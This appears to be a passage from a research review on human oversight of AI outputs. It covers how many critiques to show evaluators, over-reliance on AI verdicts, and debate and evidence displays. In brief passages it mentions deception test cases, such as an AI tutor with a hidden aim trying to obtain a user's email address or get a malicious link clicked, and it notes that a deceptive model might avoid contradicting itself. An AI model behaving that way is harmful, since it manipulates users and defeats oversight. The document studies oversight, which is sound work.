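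- H the harm that then results.

B, C and H must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work saved or lost. The evaluator pays C in every case, gains B with probability p, and loses H with probability (1 − p)a. Showing the critique is worthwhile if

pB − C − (1 − p)aH > 0

Moving the terms without p to the right gives p(B + aH) > C + aH, and therefore

p > (C + aH) / (B + aH)

With B = 10, C = 2, a = 0.25 and H = 8, the threshold is 4/12, or one third. The table changes one number at a time:

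| Case | Change | Show if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 33% |
| Missed flaw is very costly | B = 100 | 4% |
| Evaluator rejects every spurious critique | a = 0 | 20% |
| Evaluator accepts every spurious critique | a = 1 | 56% |
| Critique is hard to check | C = 5 | 58% |
| Critique is a nitpick | B = 1 | Never |

Supporters of long lists can accept this formula but dispute the numbers. If overlooking a flaw could cause a serious accident, even a critique with a one-in-twenty chance of being valid is worth showing. Some programmers already behave this way. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that researchers once thought nobody would use a tool with many false positives, but observes that some communities of developers had come to accept such tools, at least in some domains.

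Nitpicks are not worth showing, even if they are certainly valid, because the effort of checking one outweighs any benefit it could bring. A critique that repeats another on the list is not worth showing either, since it adds almost no benefit.

On tasks that people judge poorly, which are the focus of scalable oversight, critiques take longer to check and evaluators accept more spurious ones, which raises the threshold. But people also miss more flaws by themselves, so a valid critique is more useful, which lowers the threshold.

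The formula treats each critique separately, so it leaves out the main argument for short lists, which is that a spurious critique makes people less attentive to later ones. Suppose each spurious critique causes the evaluator to overlook, on average, a fraction m of one later valid critique. This adds mB to the cost of a false alarm, and the threshold becomes

p > (C + aH + mB) / (B + aH + mB)

If m is 0.2, the threshold rises from 33% to 43% in the starting case and from 4% to 20% when B is 100. However large B becomes, the threshold never falls below m/(1 + m), which is about 17% here, because the more a flaw matters, the more harm it does to overlook a valid critique of it. High stakes therefore justify a longer list, but not showing everything unless m is close to zero.

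Both versions assume that evaluators accept every valid critique and that the system knows p. In practice, the system has to estimate p from a model's confidence score, and if the model is overconfident, the system will show too many critiques.

### What developers report

The largest recent survey of developers who receive AI comments is by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they surveyed 2,590 more, drawn at random from people who had recently commented on code there. The response rate was 9%. The table gives the share of respondents who met each problem with AI comments at least half the time:

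| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Missed important issues | 54% |
| Too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Nitpicking | 42% |
| Too many comments | 39% |
| Inaccurate | 35% |
| Hard or slow to verify | 28% |
| Duplicates | 16% |

The most common problem was low recall, which supports the case for longer lists, but many developers also found the lists too long. Respondents reported wordiness and nitpicking more often than inaccuracy, so a filter that removed only spurious comments would leave much of the wordiness and nitpicking. Still, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse.

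Interviewees described both kinds of harm that the threshold formula includes. One had seen colleagues follow plausible but senseless comments and introduce new problems into the code. Another said the company's first review bot had been so noisy that people would now ignore it. In the survey, only 4% of respondents said they mostly ignored AI comments, and 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. However, 45% said that at least half the time, code authors did not engage with the AI comments on their code. People may notice others ignoring AI comments more readily than they notice themselves doing it.

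Respondents also worried about over-reliance. Forty-six percent feared at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Developers suggested helpful remedies for the other severe problems with AI review, but not for this one.

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on 341 public Python projects on GitHub. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates don't show that Copilot was the most accurate, because the reviewers made different kinds of comments. Of the resolved comments, 89% of Codex's were about functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which more often suggested changes to documentation or a different approach. Small changes of that kind are often easier to accept. Developers also resolved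 more of the comments that came with a ready-made edit (75.5%, compared with 64.6% without one), while the length of a comment made little practical difference.

Cynthia and colleagues then read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved. The most common reason for rejecting a comment was that the code was deliberate (112 discussions), followed by the comment being incorrect (67). A reviewer that does not know the author's intentions will keep flagging deliberate choices, however well it understands code. But these discussions are not typical of unresolved comments, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 received any reply. The other 93% may have been wrong, trivial or unread.

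In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026) tried to connect noisy comments with failed pull requests. They used keywords to identify comments about important problems, such as crashes and security holes, in 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that developers had closed without merging. In 60.2% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were about such problems. The researchers conclude that noise contributed to the failures, but they did not make the same count for merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

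Developers also disagree about how much noise is acceptable. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute over Sashiko, an AI reviewer for changes to the Linux kernel. Andrew Morton wanted to make it mandatory for memory-management code, and pointed out that it found real bugs about 60% of the time. Lorenzo Stoakes, who considered it too noisy, replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If every review had five comments and each successful review contained only one real bug, 12% of the comments would be valid. In *Everyone insane or what?* (2026), another developer, pbonzini, answered that human maintainers also raise false positives but call them questions, and that most colleagues they had asked found Sashiko's false-positive rate acceptable.

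### How teams filter the comments

Many teams have a person review the AI's comments before the recipient sees them. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 46% of those who described how they used AI for review had it generate comments and posted only some of them, and 39% edited comments before posting. Only 23% let the AI post its comments automatically. One interviewee had tried this, but colleagues complained that the bot was too wordy, so the interviewee now runs it privately and sorts through the results. Another has the tool present comments one at a time because they found reading 15 at once intolerable.

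Teams also try to get better comments from the model. Fifty-five percent of respondents had used or seen instructions written for a particular team or project, which can describe deliberate choices the model would otherwise criticise. The same share had used or seen reviews of one change by several AI agents, or by one agent in several passes. Developers rated this highly for improving precision, but some found that the extra passes caught the same problems again.

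Uber filters comments by machine. Choudhary, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *uReview*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. Three AI assistants, which look for bugs, breaches of coding rules and security problems, write comments on a change.
2. A second model gives each comment a confidence score, and the system drops those below a threshold. The threshold depends on the assistant, the programming language and the type of comment.
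3. The system merges comments that make the same point.
4. It removes types of comment that developers have rarely found valuable in the past.

The separate thresholds fit the formula because the benefit of a valid comment and the effort of checking it vary by type. Uber's developers rated comments about style and readability poorly, and comments about bugs and missing error handling well. Bond and Ketkar (2026), in *Building uReview*, report that the system still filters out duplicates and low-value comments, and now serves AI agents as well as people.

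Choudhary and colleagues concluded from early development that a few useful comments were better than many, because developers quickly lost confidence in a tool that made poor ones. Engineers who rated comments marked 75% as useful, and developers addressed about 65%. To measure how many were addressed, Uber runs the reviewer five more times on the final code and counts a comment as addressed if no similar comment appears. This is a better test than checking whether a line has changed, but it relies on the same system that wrote the comment, so a spurious comment that does not come up again counts as addressed even if the developer ignored it.

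## The case for showing evidence or opposing arguments instead of objections

Every critique in a list pushes the evaluator towards the conclusion that the answer is flawed, however long the list is. Some researchers would rather show evaluators evidence or opposing arguments and let them draw their own conclusions. In the example of the quiet king, the evaluator could see the line that thanks "Minecraft Steve", with no comment on whether the summary should have mentioned the video game. Or the evaluator could read one argument that the summary is good and another that it is poor.

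They reason that a model can write an objection to almost any answer, and a reader who trusts the model may accept the objection without checking it. A quotation from a source gives no verdict, so readers have to work out for themselves what it means for the answer. The quotation can help even when the model's conclusion is wrong, because the model may have found the right page but misread it. Opposing arguments do contain conclusions, but readers cannot accept both, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in each.

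*A Beautiful Mind* (2025), a paper on AI tools for reasoning, criticises the usual design, in which an AI makes a recommendation and then defends it. It argues for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. The idea draws on Miller's 2023 proposal for "Evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each option and recommend none. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin complaint, for which the system would rule out unlikely conditions, list several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and set out the evidence for and against each.

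There is good evidence that an AI's conclusions influence people's decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowdworkers made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they made more errors than people who saw no suggestion, whether the suggestion was a label alone or came with written reasoning or highlighted text. Among those who saw only the label, tutors answered 66.0% of these questions incorrectly and crowdworkers 75.5%.

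Sources seem to steer people less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on AI answers that listed sources, and were more confident in their own answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations from a language model as aids for checking whether an AI's answers were true. Both made checking more efficient without making it less accurate. But explanations increased people's trust in the AI and were associated with poorer detection of its errors, while passages reduced reliance on it, sometimes too much.

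### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They took the output of one AI fact-checker and varied how much of it people saw. The fact-checker handles each sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, word for word.
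4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It rates each claim, and then the whole sentence, as accurate or inaccurate.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left about 33 ratings per sentence. The AI's verdict was the majority rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 24 of 33 ratings were "accurate", the confidence was 73%. These confidence scores matched the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

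They then used confidence to decide which sentences people should rate. If it was above 62%, they accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority vote of several people, who worked without AI help:

| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences it was unsure about. The researchers therefore used the AI's verdicts on the 1,638 sentences where it was confident, which were right about 92% of the time, and people's votes on the other 280. Together these were 89.3% accurate, a little better than the AI alone. The gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers used the same data to choose the 62% threshold that separated the two groups.

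Next, they tested whether AI help could make people more accurate on the 280 hard sentences. One group worked unaided and nine others each saw a different form of help. One form was search results alone, and another was search results with the selected quotations, which the researchers call evidence. Six forms combined the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores in different ways. The last was a pair of opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The table shows the average accuracy of individual participants, which is usually lower than that of a majority vote:

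| Help shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases | 64.9% |

(One figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical tests use 67.3%.)

Evidence was the only form of help that made a significant difference. It raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, although they never saw the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without.

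Verdicts with reasoning helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. On sentences where the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model implies that seeing quotations, reasoning and verdicts cut participants' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 54%. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning cut them by about 30%, and a bare verdict did no significant harm. Offering participants a bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce the harm. Critiques may carry the same risk, because a critique is also a verdict with reasoning attached.

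The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm of verdicts. It had a p-value of 0.023, which means that a difference this large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be

1 − (1 − 0.023)⁹ ≈ 19%

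When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy, people scored 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, a difference that was no longer significant.

### Why the choice of cases changes the result

The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right about the cases that reach people. Suppose a display adds g percentage points to people's accuracy where the AI is right and takes away l points where it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the overall change is

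p × g − (1 − p) × l

A hypothetical display with a g of 15 and an l of 20 would raise accuracy by 10.7 points on all 1,918 sentences, where p is 0.877, but by only 1.2 points on the 280 hard ones, where p is 0.605. A display that includes the AI's verdict can therefore do very well in a trial on ordinary cases but be almost useless on the cases that people actually receive. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the more leading displays beat evidence when the AI was more confident.

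Trials of critiques have the same problem. An evaluator who accepts every objection does well when nearly every answer is flawed, as in Saunders and colleagues' test with misleading summaries, but badly when most answers are sound.

### What happened with practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with the same pool of crowdworkers, many of whom had by then done more fact-checking. Without help, people were now right on 74.1% of the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3% and slightly higher than the accuracy with evidence in the earlier round. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. People who saw everything, including the verdicts, reasoning and confidence scores, were now right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than people without help. Verdicts and reasoning without confidence scores had no significant effect.

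The researchers did not track the same individuals across rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker participants dropping out. They report that combining the AI's confident verdicts with ratings from people who saw evidence reached 91.3% on the full set, but acknowledge that practice may have contributed. In the later round, when both groups were experienced, the combined system scored 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

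Professional evaluators probably resemble the practised group more than the first group. If so, they may gain little from evidence on tasks like this one and could lose accuracy if they also see the AI's conclusions. On harder tasks, where practice doesn't make up for missing knowledge, evidence might stay useful for longer.

### Arguments for both answers

Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing cases, which made them less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Accuracy was a little lower than without help, though the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers point out that they had not trained the model to argue both sides. Their display also contained twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have stopped reading.

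Recchia and colleagues tested opposing arguments in an experiment with 192 people. Each answered four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose these subjects because few participants would know much about them. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right. (Some designers recommend an initial judgment like this as a guard against over-reliance.)
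2. Half of them read an AI-written argument for each answer. The others skipped this step.
3. Everyone questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they wished.
4. They revised their answer and its probability.

The model had correctly answered three of each participant's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was usually right but sometimes wrong.

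Reading both arguments first made people more cautious about following the model. The researchers measured movement towards the model's answer in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives that answer. The average shift was 1.60 for people who only questioned the model and 1.07 for people who first read both arguments. Someone who started undecided, at 50%, would end at 83% after the larger shift and 74% after the smaller one.

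Reading both arguments did not clearly make participants more accurate. Those who read both were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Neither group beat the model, which was right 75% of the time. Participants had been right 55% of the time before any help, so most of their improvement came from consulting a model that knew more than they did.

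The opposing arguments did appear to help when the model's original answer was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight. On these questions, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. This result needs confirmation because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and each participant had only one such question.

People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation, so people only had to follow it. In 40 others, people found contradictions in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. This is encouraging, but Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model, or one with consistent but mistaken beliefs, might not contradict itself.

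Reading both arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate, according to the Brier score. This score takes the gap between the stated probability and the truth, squares it, and averages the results. If someone gives an answer an 80% chance, the squared gap is 0.04 if it is right (0.2²) and 0.64 if it is wrong (0.8²). Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes are especially costly. The group that read both arguments scored 0.376 and the other group 0.329. (Some versions of the score add up the gaps for both answers, so the difference between the groups means more than the scores themselves.)

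Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliability. The group without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was right three times out of four, so high confidence usually helped their score. With a less reliable model, the same trust might have given that group the worse score.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AIs argued opposing sides than after a single AI advised them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Among people whose earlier beliefs agreed with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while the single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate helps people.

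The results may differ partly because the experiments compared opposing arguments with different baselines. Recchia and colleagues note that in earlier studies where debate did well, the single adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so trusting it was no better than chance. In their own experiment, the baseline was a model that gave its real answer and was right 75% of the time. They knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with the honest advice of a leading model.

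### Looking for evidence after seeing the answer

In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, on the same kinds of subjects as before. The freelancers first gave their own probabilities and then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without other AI tools.

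The research questions did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people who did not were right 74% of the time. A separate group of ten people, who used the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study and two others scored very poorly, but the group was too small to support firm conclusions.

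People were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their written comments suggest why. Several had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

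The poor quality of the suggested research questions was probably part of the problem. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, an expert judged whether the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and on average only 39% would. In the first wave of the study, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than the others. The difference disappeared in the second wave, which was smaller and offered $15 for each correct answer.

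*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that people with access to sources do not always check claims independently. In the experiment, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while searching for information with a chatbot, but many still relied on the chatbot, and some checked its claims by asking it again.

These results seem to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helped. One likely explanation is that people in the evidence group never saw the AI's verdict, whereas the freelancers read the AI's full answer before starting their research. If this is right, adding sources to an AI's conclusion will help less than replacing the conclusion with sources. But the experiments also differed in difficulty and in who chose the sources. Someone can check a fact about strawberries against a short quotation, while a question about hearsay evidence may require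 legal knowledge that they can't gain from 20 minutes of searching.

Evaluators of AI answers are often in the freelancers' position, because they have to see the answer they are grading. A confident, well-written answer is itself a one-sided argument. This weakens the case for replacing critiques with evidence alone, since a critique at least gives the evaluator an argument against the answer.

Questioning the model is not a dependable remedy either. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining it had helped. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts of the factual questions, they found that people sent an average of 4.52 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.60 when they ended with the wrong one. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations,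 so these figures do not show that questioning the model made people worse. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many of the successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Evaluators who do this cannot catch the model's errors on subjects they don't know.

### Showing the model's two likeliest answers

Another option is to show more than one possible answer without arguing equally hard for each. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers according to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. This is similar to offering a second opinion, although both answers come from the same model.

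The researchers took their questions from nine existing collections, which covered factual knowledge, long texts, reasoning puzzles and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They tested the display on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and people who saw the two answers were right 38.3% of the time, about as often as the model (37.7%).

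The improvement came mainly from questions that the model had answered correctly:

| | People alone | With the two likeliest answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |

Only the first change was statistically significant. When the model was wrong, people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. They also tended to favour the first of the two suggestions, even when the second was correct.

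Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. If over-reliance is defined more strictly as doing worse than one would have done alone, the averages do not show it, because accuracy rose slightly even when the model was wrong. But the display did harm on some questions. In 15 cases, neither suggestion was right and most people who saw them answered wrongly, although most of those working alone had answered correctly. In 24 cases, a correct suggestion changed the majority answer from wrong to right.

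The researchers read through these cases and concluded that suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check, for example by showing people what to look for in a long story. On tedious tasks, such as evaluating a long logical expression, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the work. Critiques may follow the same pattern. An objection that points to a particular line is quick to check, but evaluators may accept an objection without checking it if they would have to redo a calculation.

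The benefit was much smaller when the researchers combined several people's answers. A majority vote of people working alone was right 35.2% of the time, and a majority vote of people with the display was right 38.5% of the time. Voting probably removes some of the same individual errors that the display corrects, so the display might help less if a developer already collects several ratings per answer. Only 46 people used the display. All the participants were lay raters, and experts might have responded differently.

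### Does it matter more which cases people see?

Xu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is finding the cases where human judgment would improve on the AI's. Across 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority votes were right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a system that always chose correctly between them would reach 77.8%. The best system the researchers could build from confidence scores reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the model alone. They estimate that their experiment was far too small to detect such a difference reliably.

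The results on the 122 hard questions support the same point. Showing people the two most likely answers raised their majority-vote accuracy by 3.3 points. Choosing perfectly between the model and people working without help would have raised accuracy from the model's 37.7% to 53.3%. No real system could do this, since it would need to know in advance who was right, but better selection has more potential to raise accuracy than this display.

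The model's low confidence was a poor guide to where people would do better than it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure about, but in this one they were slightly less accurate than the model even on the questions where it was least confident. On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't help identify its mistakes.

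The type of task may be a better guide. In one set of conversations, an AI tutor had a hidden aim. People were better at noticing social manipulation, such as attempts to get someone's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats, such as suspicious links. A developer could have people check for manipulation and the model check for technical threats, although the researchers did not test this.

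The display still matters when cases are selected for human review, because evaluators have to judge the cases they receive, and the display can determine whether they add anything to the AI's own judgment. Jain and colleagues conclude that researchers should test selection and display together, because each affects how well the other works.

### Would the same results hold for critiques?

None of these experiments compared evidence or opposing arguments with a list of critiques. Participants rated sentences as accurate or inaccurate, or answered questions with known answers. Evaluators who read critiques often make less clear-cut judgments, such as how serious a flaw is or which of several flaws matters most.

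A critique can also contain evidence. "This summary is poor" is only a verdict, but if a critique quotes the line about "Minecraft Steve" and objects that the summary ignores it, the evaluator can check that objection. The harm Jain and colleagues found from verdicts and reasoning may be smaller when an objection is this specific, although their participants also saw quotations and were still misled. To test this directly, researchers could show one group the objections with quotations and another group only the quotations.

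Evidence alone may not be enough when its meaning is hard to see. An evaluator who knows nothing about video games might read the line about Minecraft and not realise that it changes the setting. Google's engineers had a similar difficulty with the warning about text formatting. For a subtle bug or a mistaken step in a proof, there may be no outside source to quote, and if the relevant line were highlighted without an explanation, the evaluator would still have to work out what is wrong with it.

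The choice of evidence can also steer people. Jain and colleagues trained their fact-checker to look for both supporting and contradicting pages, but a model that looked for only one kind could mislead people with genuine quotations. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem arise by accident when they tested a different method, in which the model split each question into smaller ones for people and the model to answer. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method gave the wrong final verdict on every deception case in the test.

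Opposing arguments have a different weakness. They can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. A model that has to argue against a sound answer must exaggerate a minor fault or invent a serious one. A balanced display therefore includes a spurious critique of every sound answer, and likewise a misleading defence of every flawed one. A model asked only for critiques can return none if it finds nothing wrong.

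This is a drawback when the model is usually right. If its preferred answer is right 75% of the time, people who see two equally polished arguments must choose correctly more than 75% of the time to beat someone who accepts the model's preference. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker AI models acted as judges. When the stronger model's preferred answer was right, the judges were less accurate after a debate than after hearing only the argument for that answer. Recchia and colleagues did not find this difference among people. A developer could tell evaluators which side the model prefers and how strongly, but that would reveal the verdict the display was meant to leave out.

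Supporters of opposing arguments can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Someone who always accepts the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, but will never catch an error. In signal-detection terms, this person's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, so their judgments don't help identify flawed answers. Evaluators with a slightly lower average who sometimes notice the model's mistakes would be more useful for oversight. Whether they would also be more useful for training depends on how many sound answers they reject.

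## Whether more critiques make judgments more accurate or only harsher

Lower ratings, such as those in the summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, do not show whether critiques made evaluators more accurate or only harsher. To find out, researchers need to measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with and without critiques.

Suppose an evaluator working alone flags 50% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones, and a list of critiques raises the hit rate to 75%. What this means depends on the false-alarm rate:

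| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct if half of answers are flawed | Correct if one in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 70.0% | 86.0% |
| With critiques, harsher only | 75% | 27% | 1.29 | −0.03 | 74.0% | 73.2% |
| With critiques, more accurate | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 | 82.5% | 88.5% |

If false alarms rise to 27%, sensitivity (d′) stays near 1.3, so the critiques have only made the evaluator harsher. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ rises to 1.96, so the evaluator has become better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. The average rating would fall in both cases.

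The share of correct judgments can also be misleading. The evaluator who only became harsher judges more answers correctly when half of them are flawed, because they started out too lenient for that mix. When one answer in ten is flawed, the same change lowers the share of correct judgments from 86% to 73%.

The critique experiments lack the false-alarm rates needed for this test. In Saunders and colleagues' trial of misleading summaries, critiques raised the share of planted flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%. If labellers had marked down 10% of sound summaries without critiques and 21% with them, d′ would be about 0.67 in both cases. Naming the planted flaw is better evidence of accuracy than giving a lower rating, because a labeller can't identify the flaw just by being harsher. Still, a labeller who copied every critique would also name the flaw whenever one of the critiques mentioned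 it.

The test of CriticGPT on "flawless" answers cannot supply the missing rate either, because nobody had established which of those answers were truly sound.

### How false alarms build up along a list

A longer list gives an evaluator more chances to be wrong about a sound answer. If, as in the earlier example, the evaluator wrongly accepts 10% of spurious critiques, and the acceptances are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of n is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 10% for one critique, 27% for three and 57% for eight. Hits build up in the same way. Suppose each critique of a flawed answer has a 30% chance of naming a real flaw and convincing the evaluator. For simplicity, ignore any spurious critiques of flawed answers. If the evaluator flags every answer for which they accept at least one critique, the results are:

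| Critiques shown | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct if half of answers are flawed | Correct if one in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 60% | 84% |
| Three | 66% | 27% | 1.01 | 69% | 72% |
| Eight | 94% | 57% | 1.40 | 69% | 48% |
| Eight, but two must convince | 74% | 19% | 1.55 | 78% | 81% |

On these assumptions, eight critiques carry more information than one, because d′ nearly doubles. But they also make the evaluator so harsh that most sound answers fail, and when few answers are flawed, this harm far outweighs the benefit of the extra information. The last row shows that the evaluator could keep that benefit by failing an answer only when at least two critiques are convincing. Under that rule, a critic that writes eight objections to every answer would cause only 19% of sound answers to fail.

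A rule like that suits some tasks better than others. An essay with one doubtful claim may still deserve a good grade, but a single proven error invalidates a proof, so an evaluator would be wrong to wait for a second. An evaluator who can verify errors conclusively also has a false-alarm chance well below 10% per critique, so the problem is smaller on tasks where errors can be verified this way.

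The calculation also leaves out flaws that evaluators find by themselves, and they may find fewer when they are shown a list. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, assisted labellers used about as many critiques from the model as unaided labellers found in total. Since the assisted group found only about 50% more in total, they must have written roughly half as many of their own as the unaided group. Some of that drop is harmless, because labellers don't need to write an objection that is already on the list. If part of the drop comes from labellers searching less, the true gain in hits is smaller than the gain in the table.

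### One evaluator, eight decisions

The assumption that acceptances are independent is wrong for many people. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions at once for improving a short proposal for a data analysis. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws: one cited an invented or misapplied theory, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure unsuited to the document. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a short reason for each decision. The main comparison covered 129 students.

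Because the experiment included both sound and flawed suggestions, its results allow a calculation of d′. Here a hit means accepting a sound suggestion and a false alarm means accepting a flawed one:

| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | d′ | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 81% | 65% | 0.5 | 30.8% |
| Decisions with written reasons | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | 15.6% |

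Students who only made decisions were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. If their acceptances had been independent, at most about 8% of them would have accepted all eight suggestions (0.81⁴ × 0.65⁴), but almost a third did. The students who accepted all eight took a median of 53 seconds over the whole list, compared with 121 seconds for others in the same group. Writing reasons made students much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but the number who accepted everything was still ten times what would be expected if acceptances were independent.

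When acceptances cluster in this way, the average false-alarm rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, one evaluator in ten accepts every critique and the other nine accept none. The chance that an evaluator accepts a wrong objection to a sound answer is then 10%, however long the list is. But the hits come from that same evaluator, who is only repeating the list. Averages over many evaluators can hide this, so studies should also report how many evaluators accept or reject everything.

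Tao and colleagues did not vary the number of suggestions, so their experiment cannot show whether eight were harder to judge than three. The students were also revising their own work in a class exercise rather than grading someone else's answer for pay. Authors may reject valid advice because it does not suit their purpose, which outside evaluators have less reason to do.

### How much eight critiques are worth

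Critiques can also depend on one another because of how the models produce them. If a model misreads a passage, all eight of its critiques may rest on that misreading, and a second model trained on similar data may make the same mistake. An evaluator who treats the eight critiques as independent evidence will be too confident.

Statisticians have a standard way to express this. Suppose n judges rate something, each with the same error variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of their ratings then has an error variance of

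v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent judges would have an error variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Eight judges are equivalent to eight independent judges if the correlation between them (r) is 0, to about 1.4 if r is 0.7 (8 / 5.9), and to one if r is 1. Adding more judges never raises this number above 1/r.

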